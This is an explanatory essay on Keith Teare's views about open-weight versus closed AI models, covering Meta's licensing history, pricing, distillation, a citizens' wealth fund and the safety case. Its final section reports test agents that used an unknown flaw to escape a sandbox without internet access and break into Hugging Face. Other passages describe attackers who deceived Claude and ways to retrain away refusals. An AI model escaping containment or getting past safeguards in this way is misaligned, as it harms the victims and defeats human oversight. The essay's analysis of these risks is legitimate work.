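# Keith Teare on open and closed AI models

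## What open weights are, and how Meta's policy changed

Keith Teare is a technology entrepreneur and investor who writes the weekly newsletter *That Was The Week*. In 1994 he co-founded Easynet, one of Britain's early internet providers. He then ran RealNames, which let people type plain words into a browser instead of a web address. It closed in 2002 after Microsoft ended the deal it depended on. In 2005 he helped Michael Arrington start the news site TechCrunch. His current company, SignalRank, buys stakes in startups at their Series B round, roughly the point where a young company has a working product and wants money to grow. Each issue of the newsletter combines an editorial by Teare with articles by other people. He says he often includes articles he entirely disagrees with, so reprinting an article doesn't mean he endorses it. He discusses each issue with the writer Andrew Keen on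 Keen's podcast, *Keen On America*. One subject of the newsletter is whether AI companies should let anyone download their models. As a startup investor, Teare has an interest in the answer, but it isn't obvious which answer would benefit him, because plentiful free models help startups that build on them and hurt those that sell access to their own.

A language model is mostly a very large file of numbers, called *weights*. During training, the developer's computers adjust these numbers repeatedly until the model predicts text well, and this is the expensive part. Running the model afterwards requires the weights. Some developers publish the file so that anyone can download and run the model. Such a model is called an *open-weight model*, even if the developer doesn't publish the training data and code. Other developers keep the file to themselves, and outsiders can use these *closed models*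 only through the developer's service or a licensed host's. The models behind ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini are closed.

The computer needed to run a model depends on how much memory the model's weights fill. Developers usually store each weight (or parameter) in 16 bits, which is two bytes, so a model with 30 billion weights fills 60 billion bytes, or about 55 gigabytes as computers count memory. SiliconANGLE's *Meta releases open-weights Muse Glimmer model with 30B parameters* (2026) gives the same figure and reports that Meta's engineers got the model under 20 gigabytes, small enough for a home computer with one ordinary graphics card. Developers usually shrink a model by rounding its weights. At five bits per weight, the same model needs less than 19 gigabytes but loses some accuracy.

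### What the file lets people do

A law firm that has a model's weights can run the model on an offline computer, so clients' documents never leave the building. A customer of a closed service has to rely on the developer's promises about data, and the price can depend on those promises. The cloud company Vercel lists a "Contributor" version of Meta's Muse Spark 1.2 that runs on the same weights as the ordinary version but costs substantially less. In exchange, Meta trains its models on the customer's prompts and the responses.

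People with the weights can also *fine-tune* the model, which means training it further to change how it behaves. In March 2023, a Stanford group fine-tuned the smallest of Meta's LLaMA models, which could continue a text but was poor at following instructions. They trained it on 52,000 worked examples generated with an OpenAI model, and the whole job cost under $600. Some closed developers also sell fine-tuning, but they decide what customers may train for and keep the resulting weights.

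Then there is permanence. When OpenAI launched GPT-5 in August 2025 it took the older GPT-4o out of ChatGPT the same day, and brought it back for paying customers only after many of them complained. Meta's Llama is in a different position. In The Nightly's *What you need to know from Mark Zuckerberg's 6500-word vision* the family appears to be on its way to retirement, yet every copy that anyone has downloaded still runs and will go on running. (Safety critics object to exactly this: as Time pointed out, companies that keep their weights can bar bad actors from using them.)

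Many users don't want to run a model themselves, so they rent open-weight models from hosting companies. They still benefit from the open weights, because several hosts can offer the same model and a customer who dislikes one can move to another. A closed model may also have several hosts, but its developer licenses all of them.

### Open weights and open source

Meta called its Llama models "open source", but as Fortune (2025) noted, many people argue that they don't meet the strict definition. That definition comes from the Open Source Initiative, which has judged software licences since 1998 and published a version for AI in October 2024. To count as *open-source AI*, a model must come with its code, enough information about the training data for a skilled person to build a substantially equivalent system, and the freedom to use, study, change and share it for any purpose.

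Llama does not meet the Initiative's requirements on permitted uses or on data. Under the best-known clause in its licence, a company whose products had more than 700 million monthly users when Meta released the model must ask Meta for a separate licence, which Meta may refuse. A startup that passes that number later does not need one. In practice the clause affects a handful of Meta's largest rivals and hardly anyone else, but the Initiative's rules forbid discrimination against any group. Meta's use policy also bans military work, among other things, though in November 2024 Meta made an exception for American defence agencies and their contractors. Before Llama 3.1, users could not train a competing language model on Llama's output. With Llama 4, Meta withheld the licence from companies based in the European Union.

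Meta said it trained Llama 3 on about 15 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words) from publicly available sources, but it did not name the sources.

How much this matters depends on what someone wants to do. A developer building a private assistant loses very little, but a researcher can't find out whether the model learned from a particular book, or rebuild it without that book. A better licence doesn't solve the researcher's problem. Meta released Muse Glimmer, its small model of August 2026, under Apache 2.0, a standard software licence that lets anyone use, alter and sell the work. In *Introducing Muse Glimmer*, the programmer Simon Willison (2026) welcomed this as a step up from the "janky" Llama licences. But as The Nightly observed, users still don't get everything that went into making the model, so it is open-weight rather than open-source AI.

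### The releases in order

| Model | Date | Parameters (billions) | Terms |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 24 February 2023 | 7, 13, 33, 65 | Research only, by application |
| Llama 2 | 18 July 2023 | 7, 13, 70 | Llama licence, commercial use allowed |
| Mistral 7B | 27 September 2023 | 7.3 | Apache 2.0 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | December 2023 | 46.7 (12.9 active) | Apache 2.0 |
| Llama 3.1 | 23 July 2024 | 8, 70, 405 | Llama licence |
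| Llama 4 Scout, Maverick | 5 April 2025 | 109, 400 (17 active in each) | Llama licence |
| Muse Spark | 8 April 2026 | Not public | Closed |
| Muse Glimmer | 10 August 2026 | 30 | Apache 2.0 |
| Muse Spark Open | 15 October 2026 | 816 (42 active) | Muse Model License |

Meta sent the weights of the first LLaMA only to researchers who applied. About a week later, somebody posted them on the forum 4chan as a torrent, a file that users pass directly to one another. Meta sent takedown notices but could not get the copies back. With Llama 2, it stopped trying to choose its users and let businesses build on the model.

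Mistral, a Paris startup with two of LLaMA's authors among its founders, offered more generous terms. Its Mixtral model also popularised the *mixture of experts*, a design that most large open-weight models now share. Each layer of the network holds eight blocks of weights, and a small router picks two of them for every token. Only 12.9 billion of the 46.7 billion weights are therefore used for each token, so the model runs about as fast as one a quarter of its size, although all the weights must still fit in the computer's memory. Mistral did not stay fully open either. In February 2024 it launched its strongest model, Mistral Large, as a closed model, and it did not release its flagship under the Apache licence until Mistral Large 3 in December 2025.

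Llama 3.1 was the high point of Meta's openness. Zuckerberg presented the 405-billion-parameter version as the first open *frontier model*, meaning one of the most capable models of its time. Llama 4 went badly. Its largest version, Behemoth, never came out, as the technology writer M.G. Siegler recalled in *Meta's Open Weight Whiplash*. Meta then spent billions on new staff, put Alexandr Wang of the data company Scale AI in charge, and started again. The first resulting model came out on 8 April 2026, according to AIAL's *Muse Spark* (2026), an assessment of Meta's disclosures about training data. The model was closed, and Meta said only that it "hopes to open-source future versions", which AI Tool Briefing took as a hedge in *Meta's Muse Spark Drops*.

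Four months later Meta changed course again. On 10 August it released Muse Glimmer, which it had made by *distillation*, training one model on the outputs of another, usually stronger one. According to Hugging Face's *Meta is back with Muse Glimmer* (2026), the outputs came from a larger Muse model. The same day Meta promised to publish the weights of the much bigger Muse Spark 1.2. Patience (2026) pointed out in *Meta Reopens Its Models* that Meta had launched that model as a closed one just five days earlier. Ars Technica's *With new open models, Meta pitches another reboot* (2026) reported that the weights would follow in a few weeks.

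Meta kept the promise in a little over nine weeks, releasing the weights on 15 October under the name Muse Spark Open. PyTorch's *Muse Spark 1.2 Is Now Open Weights* (2026) confirms that this is the promised model. Meta describes it as the most capable open-weight model from an American company, and says in *Introducing Muse Spark Open, The Most Capable US Open‑Weight Model to Date* (2026) that two Mac Studio desktop computers with a terabyte of memory between them can hold the whole model. That must be a version with rounded weights, because at two bytes a weight the model would need 1.6 terabytes.

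Meta gave the open version extra safety training, so the published model is presumably slightly different from the one Meta had been serving. The new licence has "limited commercial terms" that let "many developers" use the model free, which implies that some will have to pay or ask permission. Chen (2026) mentions the conditions in the title of *Meta releases Muse Spark Open weights, reversing its closed course with conditions*. Meta also already had newer models by then. It had released Muse Spark 1.3 on 2 September without saying whether it would ever open the weights, as Constantin (2026) reported in *Meta's new AI model edges closer to OpenAI and Anthropic*. Three days before the open release, it had launched what it called its most capable models, which it offers through its paid interface and its coding tool, according to Meta's *Muse Wonder* (2026).

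In August, Siegler wrote that American companies now tend to release a model closed and open it after it has been out for a while. He expected Meta to withhold the weights of any model that reached the frontier. So far he looks right. Under Llama, Meta published the best model it had finished, but the Muse Spark model it opened in October was already two releases behind.

### Zuckerberg's two essays

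Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, argued for openness in *Open Source AI Is the Path Forward*, published with Llama 3.1 in July 2024. He expected AI to develop the way Linux had. In the early days of high-performance computing, big technology companies each sold a closed version of Unix, and few people expected a free alternative to win. Linux won because developers could change it as they liked and it cost less, and in time it also became more secure and more capable than the closed versions.

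Zuckerberg then argued that open models were good for customers, for Meta and for the world. He wrote that customers could train the model on their own data, keep that data at home, and avoid depending on a supplier who might change the terms. They could also run Llama 3.1 405B at about half the price of a closed model such as GPT-4o. He had spent years building apps under Apple's rules and did not want Meta to have to build on a rival's AI. Giving a model away cost Meta little, he wrote, because selling access to models was not its business. On safety, he argued that outsiders can inspect an open model and find its faults. He added that when everybody has similar models, large institutions with more computing power can hold small bad actors in check.

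One weakness of the Linux comparison is that Llama depended on a single company. Thousands of people at hundreds of companies write Linux, and if any one of them quits, the others carry on. Outsiders could fine-tune Llama, but nobody outside Meta had the data, or in most cases the money, to train the next one, so development stopped when Meta lost interest.

Zuckerberg signalled the retreat before Meta's products reflected it. In a July 2025 letter quoted by Fortune, he wrote that Meta would have to be "careful about what we choose to open-source". His August 2026 essay, *The Future is for Everyone*, argues for open source again, but on different grounds. He calls a balance of power "the foundation of safety" and argues that people and institutions with competing interests keep one another in check so long as no single company, government or AI system holds the strongest models. PPC Land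 counted 23 uses of "balance of power" in the essay and 16 of "open source". In Axios' *Zuckerberg* (2026), he told an interviewer that centralization worried him more than any of the specific risks other people raise. Platformer's *Superintelligence is a dragon* (2026) objected that his argument leaves out whether anyone can control the systems at all.

Meta now promises less than it did. Fox Business' *Zuckerberg lays out vision to put superintelligent AI in everyone's hands* quotes the commitment that Meta "will resume releasing some open source models soon", and the word "some" leaves Meta free to decide model by model. According to the technology newsletter Sources, a committee of independent directors will now approve the safety criteria for releases and check whether Meta has met them. Meta also now sells access to its models, so the 2024 argument that giving them away costs it little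 no longer holds for the best ones.

In Techdirt's *Zuckerberg Is Right About Open, Decentralized AI* (2026), Mike Masnick agrees with nearly everything Zuckerberg wrote about open models but doesn't trust him to act on it, because Zuckerberg began warning about concentrated power at about the time Meta stopped holding it. That seems a fair forecast of how Meta will behave, but as Masnick says himself, it doesn't affect the argument for open models.

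The 2026 essay also makes requests of Washington, which the 2024 one mostly lacked. Zuckerberg wants looser limits on training data and legal protection for distillation, and he opposes restricting foreign open-weight models, by which he mainly means Chinese ones. *Zuckerberg manifesto pushes an open-source approach on AI* (Chan, 2026) reported that the Trump administration had vowed to crack down on Chinese companies that distil American models. Zuckerberg responded that anyone should be free to "learn from anything you can observe". He was joining an existing campaign. In July, hundreds of American companies had signed a letter urging the government not to stifle open models in its effort to slow China down.

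## Competition, innovation and the ownership of intelligence

The letter, Microsoft's *Open Weights and American AI Leadership* (2026), came out on 24 July with about 25 signatories, among them Nvidia, Microsoft, Meta and Hugging Face. Lichtenberg (2026), in *Jensen Huang just used his first ever X post*, noted that OpenAI and Anthropic were missing. The list has since grown to hundreds of names, including OpenAI, Google and Mistral, but not Anthropic. The signatories argue that open weights create competition among model developers and among the cloud, chip and application companies around them, and that customers who hold the weights avoid depending on one supplier. They want Washington to widen access to computing power, invest in shared training data and testing tools, and avoid "premature restrictions".

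Keen asked Teare about the letter that week, and whether Chinese-style "open source" AI might be the answer to the dominance of the big American labs. In *Kill Bill or Kill Keith?*, Keen reports a reply about how the letter could backfire on Nvidia, whose chief executive, Jensen Huang, had promoted it, but doesn't report a yes or a no. Teare has mostly expressed his views on openness in scattered remarks like this, many of them known only in Keen's wording. None of the remarks found so far mentions Llama or Mistral by name. Together they form an argument about markets and ownership, though it supports competition better than it supports open weights.

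### From the "stack" to DeepSeek

In the internet boom, different companies owned different layers of the technology stack, with Cisco supplying the networking equipment and Amazon dealing with the customer. In an undated episode, Teare and Keen discussed the possibility that a single AI company would own every layer. Keen wrote that even Teare, "the eternal tech optimist", seemed "a little nervous". They returned to the subject when news broke of OpenAI's $6.5 billion funding round, which dates that episode to September or October 2024. In Keen's summary, they asked this time whether such companies would end apps, and perhaps economic competition.

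A startup that rents a model from a large lab and builds a product on it risks the lab launching the same product. Teare has seen something close to this. In a February 2025 conversation that Keen (2025) published as a transcript, he said he had spent most of his week building AI agents for SignalRank, with one agent taking questions and passing them to others that searched a database or drew charts. A year later Keen, in *Whoosh! That Really Was a Week in Tech*, quoted him as "retiring my own software" because OpenAI's agents were better, though this may not have been the same software. Using an open-weight model would not have made his agents better than OpenAI's, although it would have protected him from a price rise or a change of terms.

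Teare's earliest known comment on an open-weight release concerns DeepSeek, the Chinese lab whose cheap R1 model alarmed American investors in January 2025. Keen reports in *Why we need some Sputnik Thinking on Wealth Redistribution* that Teare thought AI would probably become a commodity anyway, and that OpenAI and Anthropic would keep their value. He warned that the real victims were Meta and Alphabet, which were struggling to make money from AI.

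Meta was in trouble. Fortune's *DeepSeek just flipped the AI script in favor of open source* (2025) reported that Meta had set up four "war rooms" of engineers to respond, and quoted a commentator who said of the open-model lead, "This was theirs to lose." In April, Meta's Llama 4 was poorly received. The forecast about Alphabet held for about ten months. On 29 November 2025, the summary of Teare's *The Year of Intelligence* (2025) named Google the week's biggest winner because of good reviews for its Gemini model and a chip of its own design.

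Two weeks after the DeepSeek episode, Teare himself told Keen that AI companies had sped up their product plans "mainly in response to" DeepSeek. This is his clearest statement that an open release put pressure on closed labs.

In the same conversation, Teare commented on opening markets, which readers could easily mistake for support of open weights. The American vice-president, J.D. Vance, had just told the AI summit in Paris that he was there to talk about AI's opportunities and not its safety. Teare called this a breath of fresh air for Europe, but also "an economic speech masquerading as a policy speech". He took Vance to be telling Europe to open up so that American companies could sell there, and a company can sell a closed model in an open market. He added that Vance didn't believe any European company could compete on those terms. Mistral is the obvious counter-example, but Teare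 was describing Vance's opinion and did not give his own view of the company.

The evidence on China is thin. The November 2025 summary mentions that China "reportedly" leapfrogged the United States in the global market for open models, so Teare was relaying news. He himself argued that week that "race" is the wrong word because AI has no finish line. Keen lists the questions Teare wanted people to ask instead, including whether society can share the rewards fairly.

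### The argument in four premises

That question became the subject of an editorial in July 2026, which Keen, in *Who Owns Intelligence?*, summarises. Together with the earlier remarks, it gives roughly this argument:

1. Intelligence comes from common human experience, so no single company can own it.
2. Private companies are better than governments at packaging and selling it.
3. Competition should keep those companies in check.
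4. Citizens should share the ownership, through a *Human Wealth Fund* into which every major AI company puts some of its equity.

Teare hasn't numbered his premises like this, and the third is an inference from what he said about DeepSeek and the stack. To illustrate the first two, Keen's account of the editorial compares charging people for intelligence to seizing the Earth's water and selling it back in plastic bottles. Yet Teare approves of selling intelligence, so long as private firms do it. In August, Keen's *Let Them Eat Intelligence* quoted Teare as saying that intelligence is "100 percent human" and that knowledge "should not be trapped inside experts, institutions, or companies".

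The comparison with water is slightly weak because bottling water removes it from the spring, while training a model on a library's books leaves them in place. The lab keeps the model's weights for itself, but it paid for the chips, electricity and research that produced them. The first premise therefore supports a public claim to some of the value but doesn't establish how much.

Taken alone, that premise supports open weights, because if intelligence belongs to everybody, everybody should be able to download the models. But closed labs that competed hard and gave up some of their shares would satisfy all four premises without publishing their weights. Such competition already exists. The technology analyst Evans (2026) wrote in July that the leading labs had been overtaking one another every month or two since early 2025, and that none had a lasting lead.

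Teare's case for open weights needs the further premise that rivalry among a few closed labs won't be enough. His nervousness about the stack suggests some sympathy with this premise. But Keen reports him speculating that OpenAI will soon be worth $10 trillion and Anthropic $5 trillion, which would be surprising if their product were about to become free. In Keen's summary of another undated episode, Teare doubts that AI will radically decentralise power, though he thinks people can still decide the outcome. Whether the premise is true depends partly on how an open model can affect prices in ways that a closed competitor can't.

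### How an open model limits prices

A customer will leave a closed provider once staying costs more than the alternative is worth. That puts a ceiling on the provider's price:

P = H + S + Q

H is what a host charges to run a competing open model, S is the cost of switching to that model, and Q is the extra amount the customer would pay for the closed model's better work. All three can be measured in dollars per million output tokens.

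*Open source*, a news listing from AIAIAI.FYI, cites a late-2026 Hugging Face report that put Anthropic's closed Claude Fable 5 at $50 and GLM-5.2, an open-weight Chinese model, at $4.40. In July, *As Washington panics about Chinese AI* (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026) listed two other open models, Kimi K3 from the Chinese lab Moonshot at $15 and DeepSeek V4 at 87 cents.

A software company that buys a billion output tokens a month pays $50,000 for Fable 5 and would pay $4,400 for GLM-5.2. If switching took $60,000 of engineers' time, that would come to $5 per million tokens over a year. The value of better work depends on the job, so the example below uses invented figures for two kinds of work.

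| Dollars per million output tokens | Sorting emails | Hard programming |
|---|---|---|
| H, hosting the open model | 4.40 | 4.40 |
| S, switching | 5.00 | 5.00 |
| Q, value of better quality | 3.00 | 60.00 |
| Highest price the closed lab can charge | 12.40 | 69.40 |

At $50, Anthropic loses the email work but keeps the programming. An elevenfold price difference can last because the two models sell mainly for different work. The letter's signatories expect companies to divide their work this way, keeping the most capable models for "genuine frontier problems". A real buyer would compare costs per task, because models differ in how many tokens they use. If GLM-5.2 needed twice as many tokens for the same job, H would double to $8.80.

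Q falls as open models catch up. Hugging Face's report puts them two to five months behind the best closed models, at a tenth of the cost. In July, AI Signal (2026) reported a smaller gap, based on data from the testing firm Artificial Analysis, which put Kimi K3 only a month and a half behind. Hugging Face earns its money from hosting open models and so has an interest in making them look good, but its estimate is the later of the two and the less favourable to them. If it is right, a closed lab has a few months to charge for an advance before something similar is available for much less.

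The link round-up *Notable links* (2026) argues that models have very little protection beyond brand loyalty and superficial switching costs, and that the real protection comes from the contracts and connections to company systems around them.

A cheaper closed competitor would also set a ceiling on prices. But it could later raise its price or withdraw the model, whereas customers of an open model can move to another host, as far as the licence allows. This is the best argument for the extra premise Teare needs. The ceiling rises over time, though, because closed labs keep improving their models while a downloaded model stays the same. Open weights hold prices down only while somebody keeps publishing good new ones, and Meta's reversals show how much that can depend on one company's plans.

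### Distillation, and whether Huang is hurting Nvidia

The Chinese labs now publish most of the strong open models, and their American rivals accuse them of getting there by distillation. A lab that wants to distil a competitor's model goes about it like this:

1. It trains a reasonably good model of its own, the *student*, in the ordinary way.
2. Its staff collect prompts that cover the skills they want, such as programming.
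3. They send these to the stronger model, the *teacher*, through its public interface, and save the answers.
4. They discard the bad answers. With programming they can simply run the code and see whether it works.
5. They fine-tune the student on what is left. For each prompt x and saved answer y, training adjusts the weights to reduce −log p(y | x), where p(y | x) is the probability that the student would give that answer. The student becomes more likely to answer as the teacher did.
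6. They test the student and go back for more answers where it is weak.

A company can distil its own model better than an outsider can, because it can see the probability the model assigned to every possible next token, while an outsider usually sees only the text it produces.

Distillation is cheap. MINT Research (2026) cites reports that Anthropic accused Alibaba of using roughly 25,000 fraudulent accounts to hold 28.8 million exchanges with Claude in six weeks. That is about 27 a day per account, which a busy programmer could easily match, so the accounts would have been hard to spot by volume. At Fable 5's list price, the answers would cost about $1.4 million if they averaged 1,000 tokens and $14 million if they averaged 10,000.

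The accusation against Kimi K3 is shakier. The White House adviser Michael Kratsios said that Moonshot had distilled an American model to build it. MINT Research points out that Anthropic released Fable 5 to the public on 1 July and Moonshot launched K3 on 15 July, and quotes a Moonshot employee's joke about having trained a frontier model "in JUST 15 DAYS". The short gap is evidence against Moonshot having built all of K3 from Fable 5. But Moonshot could still have done a last round of fine-tuning on Fable 5's answers in those two weeks, or distilled an older Claude earlier.

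According to Keen's summary, Teare replied to the open letter that American restrictions had kept Chinese labs from getting enough Nvidia chips, so they learned to train models cheaply by distilling American ones. By supporting open models, Huang may therefore be promoting a way of building AI that needs fewer of his chips.

The first half is partly right. A lab that is short of chips has good reason to economise, but distillation was only one way to do it. DeepSeek's December 2024 technical report on its V3 model put the final training run at about $5.6 million of chip time. Much of the saving came from a mixture-of-experts design and from using 8-bit numbers for much of the arithmetic. Distillation can also appeal to labs with plenty of chips, such as Meta, which distilled Muse Glimmer from a larger model. The student model still needs its ordinary training first, which takes a lot of chips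 however good the teacher model is.

The second half of Teare's argument looks weaker. Huang told Axios that good AI means more use, wherever it comes from, and "Whenever there's more use, you'll have to sell a lot more NVIDIA computers." Even a model that is cheap to train still needs chips to run. Moonshot had to stop taking subscriptions after K3 came out because of the demand, according to Spyglass' *How to Lose AI in 10 Days*. Teare could still be right if models become much more efficient to run. If each answer needs a tenth of the computing, people must ask for more than ten times as many answers before Nvidia sells more chips.

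Huang also has a reason he didn't give. In *Open models, narrow interests, hard questions*, Artzi (2026) suggests that Nvidia benefits when many companies train and run models and none is strong enough to design its own chips. Google is strong enough, and the summary of Teare's November 2025 episode mentions critics who thought Google's chip had pierced Nvidia's "aura of invulnerability". A few giant closed labs may well be a bigger threat to Nvidia than a cheap Chinese model.

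### Who pays for the next model

Artzi, a Cornell professor who also works for Google DeepMind, raises a more serious problem for open models. Volunteers can write open-source software in their own time, but somebody has to pay for the hardware and electricity to train a model. If the distillation allegations are true, he writes, open models are "largely hitchhiking on bills paid by the closed camp".

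The price example shows how this could go wrong. If open models pushed closed prices down to the cost of hosting, closed labs couldn't recover their research spending, and there would be fewer strong teacher models to copy. So far the labs still seem able to earn enough, and Stratechery argued in July that the frontier labs would be fine despite the Chinese models. Teare's first premise weakens the labs' complaint about copying, though not the economics behind it. They built their models from an enormous amount of other people's writing, mostly without paying for it, so they are poorly placed to object when others learn from those models. The letter's signatories defend distillation as a normal technique and want targeted laws against unlawful copying. Anthropic published its own position three days later. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for a crackdown on "industrial-scale distillation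 operations" and said the company had never advocated a ban on open weights, according to Willison.

China's government may also be paying some of the Chinese labs' costs. Artzi thinks state support is likely but impossible to measure from outside, and Spyglass asks whether cheap Chinese models amount to dumping, or selling below cost to ruin foreign competitors. Dumping normally pays off when the competitors have gone and the seller can raise prices. That only partly works with open weights, because a Chinese lab could close its next model but couldn't take back the ones already downloaded.

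Two Republican committee chairmen in the House of Representatives, Andrew Garbarino and John Moolenaar, call American companies' growing use of Chinese models a security risk. They announced an investigation into the models in July and published a report on 20 November, which The Record described in *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). They name Airbnb, DoorDash (which also signed the open-weights letter) and the maker of the coding tool Cursor as examples. They want to bar the models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure.

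Huang calls the fear of a Chinese backdoor a "misconception", since users can download these models and set their own safeguards. He is right that a model on an offline computer can't send data to China. The risk is greater for customers who use a Chinese company's own service. AIAIAI.FYI lists a report from late November that unidentified parties had accessed confidential data sent to the Chinese firm MiniMax. Even in a downloaded model, the developer could have trained a hidden behaviour into the weights, and nobody can rule that out by reading the billions of numbers they contain.

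The chairmen also warn that removing the models later would take years. If so, S is much larger than $5 per million tokens, and companies can get stuck with open models too, although they at least keep the file. The chairmen recommend building up American open models, as does Stratechery. They object to where the models come from, and their objection has little to do with openness.

### The Human Wealth Fund

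Teare was worrying about ownership well before he proposed the fund. By mid-2025, according to Keen, he was describing two possible futures, a "techno-feudal nightmare" in which a few people own everything and one in which everyone prospers. In another, undated episode, Keen says Teare imagined corporate taxes of up to 98%. The fund would work through shares rather than taxes. Keen says Teare's model is Norway, and that the fund would be "distributed to all citizens". Norway's government, however, spends part of its oil fund's return through the national budget rather than paying it to citizens. Alaska, which pays residents yearly from its own oil fund, is closer to what Keen describes.

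Suppose OpenAI and Anthropic reached the $15 trillion that Teare has speculated about, and gave the fund a tenth. That would be $1.5 trillion, or about $4,400 for each of roughly 340 million Americans. If the fund paid out 3% a year, each person would get about $130 a year, which would be too little to live on if AI took their job.

Keen doubts that it will happen at all, calling the idea "Not very realistic, I fear." He says the heads of the big AI companies can't stand one another, and he has no faith in the Trump administration to coordinate them. But the idea has become more realistic than he suggests. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, has proposed that the American government hold 5% of the company, and the Council on Foreign Relations' *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI* reports that he suggested other AI companies follow. It also raises the possibility that he mainly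 wants friends in Washington or government contracts. Winston Ma, who has written a book on the subject, told The Innovator that a "genuine consensus" was forming around a sovereign wealth fund for AI. A government stake would still differ from one owned by citizens, however, and Keen says Teare doesn't want nationalisation.

The fund also conflicts with open weights, because it is worth something only if AI companies make large profits, and open models reduce those profits by keeping prices low. People could still benefit from both, paying less for routine work while the fund earned money from the hardest work. But once every voter owned a piece of OpenAI and Anthropic, a politician who proposed restricting their free competitors could truthfully say that it would raise the value of everyone's shares.

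## Whether safety justifies restricting weights

A politician who wanted to restrict open models would probably cite safety, and the argument is serious. A developer that publishes a model's weights can't recall them, as Meta found with the first LLaMA, and can't see what people do with them. Training the model to refuse dangerous requests offers limited protection, because anyone with the weights can retrain it. Astral Codex Ten's *Open Questions On Open Weights*, an August 2026 essay opposing a ban for now, concedes that anybody can take a model its creator trained not to hack and "retrain the AI to hack all day long".

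How much this matters depends on what the models can do. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 465* that Britain's AI Security Institute found that the gap in hacking ability between open and closed models shrank this year. (Clark co-founded Anthropic, which keeps its weights closed.) A reader of Import AI quoted the Institute's warning that defenders have a "short window to prepare" before today's best hacking abilities may become available without the closed labs' safeguards. In *Locked Down*, Leicht expects the danger to spread from hacking to biology, and eventually to models that run on consumer hardware.

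### One request, two models

Suppose someone asks a model to help break into a hospital's network and steal patients' records.

| Safeguard | Closed service | Downloaded model |
|---|---|---|
| Refusal | The model's training, plus separate filters on the developer's servers | The model's training, until the user changes it |
| Monitoring | The developer can log requests and look for patterns | None, unless the user sets it up |
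| Account bans | The developer can close the account | There is no account |
| Withdrawal | The developer can switch the model off for everyone | The developer can delete only its own copy |
| Later fixes | They reach every user at once | They reach only users who install them |

All the safeguards in the middle column can fail. In November 2025 Anthropic reported that hackers it believed to be working for the Chinese state had used Claude against about 30 organisations, after telling the model they were doing defensive testing. Claude's refusals did not stop them, but Anthropic noticed the pattern, closed the accounts and warned the victims. If the hackers had used a downloaded model, its developer would not have been monitoring them.

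A hosting company can monitor and ban an attacker who rents an open-weight model from it. But he can then move to a laxer host, or run the model himself if he can afford the hardware.

The software around a model can matter as much as the model's training. After the July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, OpenAI tested how readily its models attacked computer systems they were supposed to leave alone. This tendency could fall more than a hundredfold when the models ran with ChatGPT's standard instructions and surrounding software. Someone who downloads a model's weights can run the model without those instructions or that software.

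### Marginal risk

Defenders of open weights reply that the right measure is *marginal risk*, the harm a release adds beyond what people could already do with other tools, rather than all the harm people could do with the model.

Suppose 20 people a year break into hospital computer systems with existing tools, and a new open-weight model would raise that to 50. The model's marginal risk is 30 break-ins a year. If hospitals use the same model to find and fix their weak points, and this stops 15 of the 50 break-ins, the marginal risk falls to 15. If a similar model was already available for download, the new release adds almost no risk.

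Before OpenAI published its gpt-oss models in August 2025, its staff fine-tuned the larger one for dangerous biology and hacking to see how harmful an outsider could make it. The fine-tuned model was weaker than OpenAI's closed o3 model, and in biology it was only slightly ahead of open models already available.

Keeping an American model closed prevents very little if a Chinese lab such as Moonshot or DeepSeek publishes a comparable one. Interconnects' *Kimi K3* suggests that the Chinese government follows the risks closely and would act if it measured a serious one, so its tolerance of open releases may not last. For now, the Chinese releases make Meta's easier to defend. Meta says only that Muse Spark Open leads the American open models.

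However, a test of marginal risk can understate the harm that accumulates across releases. If ten releases each add three break-ins, each developer can truthfully say that its own model made little difference. The test also excuses whoever publishes second and puts the whole burden on whoever publishes first.

The other half of the reply is that defenders need these tools too. Nvidia's Jensen Huang made this argument when he promoted the July letter, according to Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026), and Hugging Face had supplied a good example the week before. Hugging Face's *Security incident disclosure* (2026) describes how the company's staff first tried to analyse the break-in with leading closed models. The models' filters blocked the requests because they couldn't distinguish an investigator from an attacker. The staff then ran the Chinese model GLM-5.2 on their own machines, so none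 of the stolen passwords in the logs had to leave the company, and worked through more than 17,000 recorded events in hours instead of days.

Although Hugging Face's business is hosting open models, it added that its experience was not an argument against safeguards on closed ones. OpenAI has since admitted Hugging Face to a programme that gives approved defenders wider access. This would solve the problem for defenders approved in time, but a hospital under attack may not have been approved.

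Interconnects' *Claude Mythos and misguided open-weight fearmongering* (2026) notes that people raised similar alarms about open models when OpenAI withheld GPT-2 in 2019 and released GPT-4 in 2023. Those false alarms are a poor guide, though, because the earlier models couldn't break into a well-defended company and the 2026 ones can.

Astral Codex Ten favors allowing open-weight releases and seeing what happens. It argues that governments rarely prepare for a threat but react hard after the first real damage, and that a wave of AI-assisted hacking would be damaging but survivable. A ban at that point would stop new releases but leave attackers with the models they already had. The post also concedes that biological attacks are so rare that a small one might not come first as a warning. The argument is fairly convincing for hacking, but much less so for biology.

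### "The dangers are human"

Teare has made three arguments that bear on whether safety justifies restricting weights. He made them about AI in general or about the closed labs, and he isn't known to have applied any of them to open weights, so testing them on downloaded models takes them further than he has. He came closest in July, when Keen asked him about open-source AI and he replied with his point about Nvidia's chips.

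His first argument is that AI itself isn't dangerous, though people can do harm with it. He said so outright in Keen On's *Just Say It Out Loud*, and in May 2026 he defended the position against Jonathan Rauch, a senior fellow at the Brookings Institution. Keen On's *Can Keith Teare Convince Jonathan Rauch That AI Is Benign?* quotes him as saying "the dangers are human, not AI".

In Keen's summary, Teare reasoned that a language model learns only from words, works out how closely they are related, and produces an answer one word at a time, so it has no awareness or plan and is "no cleverer than a calculator". Rauch replied that single neurons are dumb too, yet a brain made of them can think. Teare answered that a model can do only what people allow. He compared AI to a prisoner whose doors humans control, and said it can send email only if someone gives it access.

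Rauch wasn't entirely reassured. He worried most, according to Keen On, that people would handle the technology irresponsibly, and Teare agreed. They also agreed that AI would disrupt many jobs in the short term.

An incident two months later cast doubt on the prison comparison. OpenAI was testing how well its models could hack, with some safeguards switched off, in an environment that was supposed to have no internet access. The agents (copies of a model that each work on a task and can use a computer) used a previously unknown software flaw to get internet access that nobody had given them, and broke into Hugging Face.

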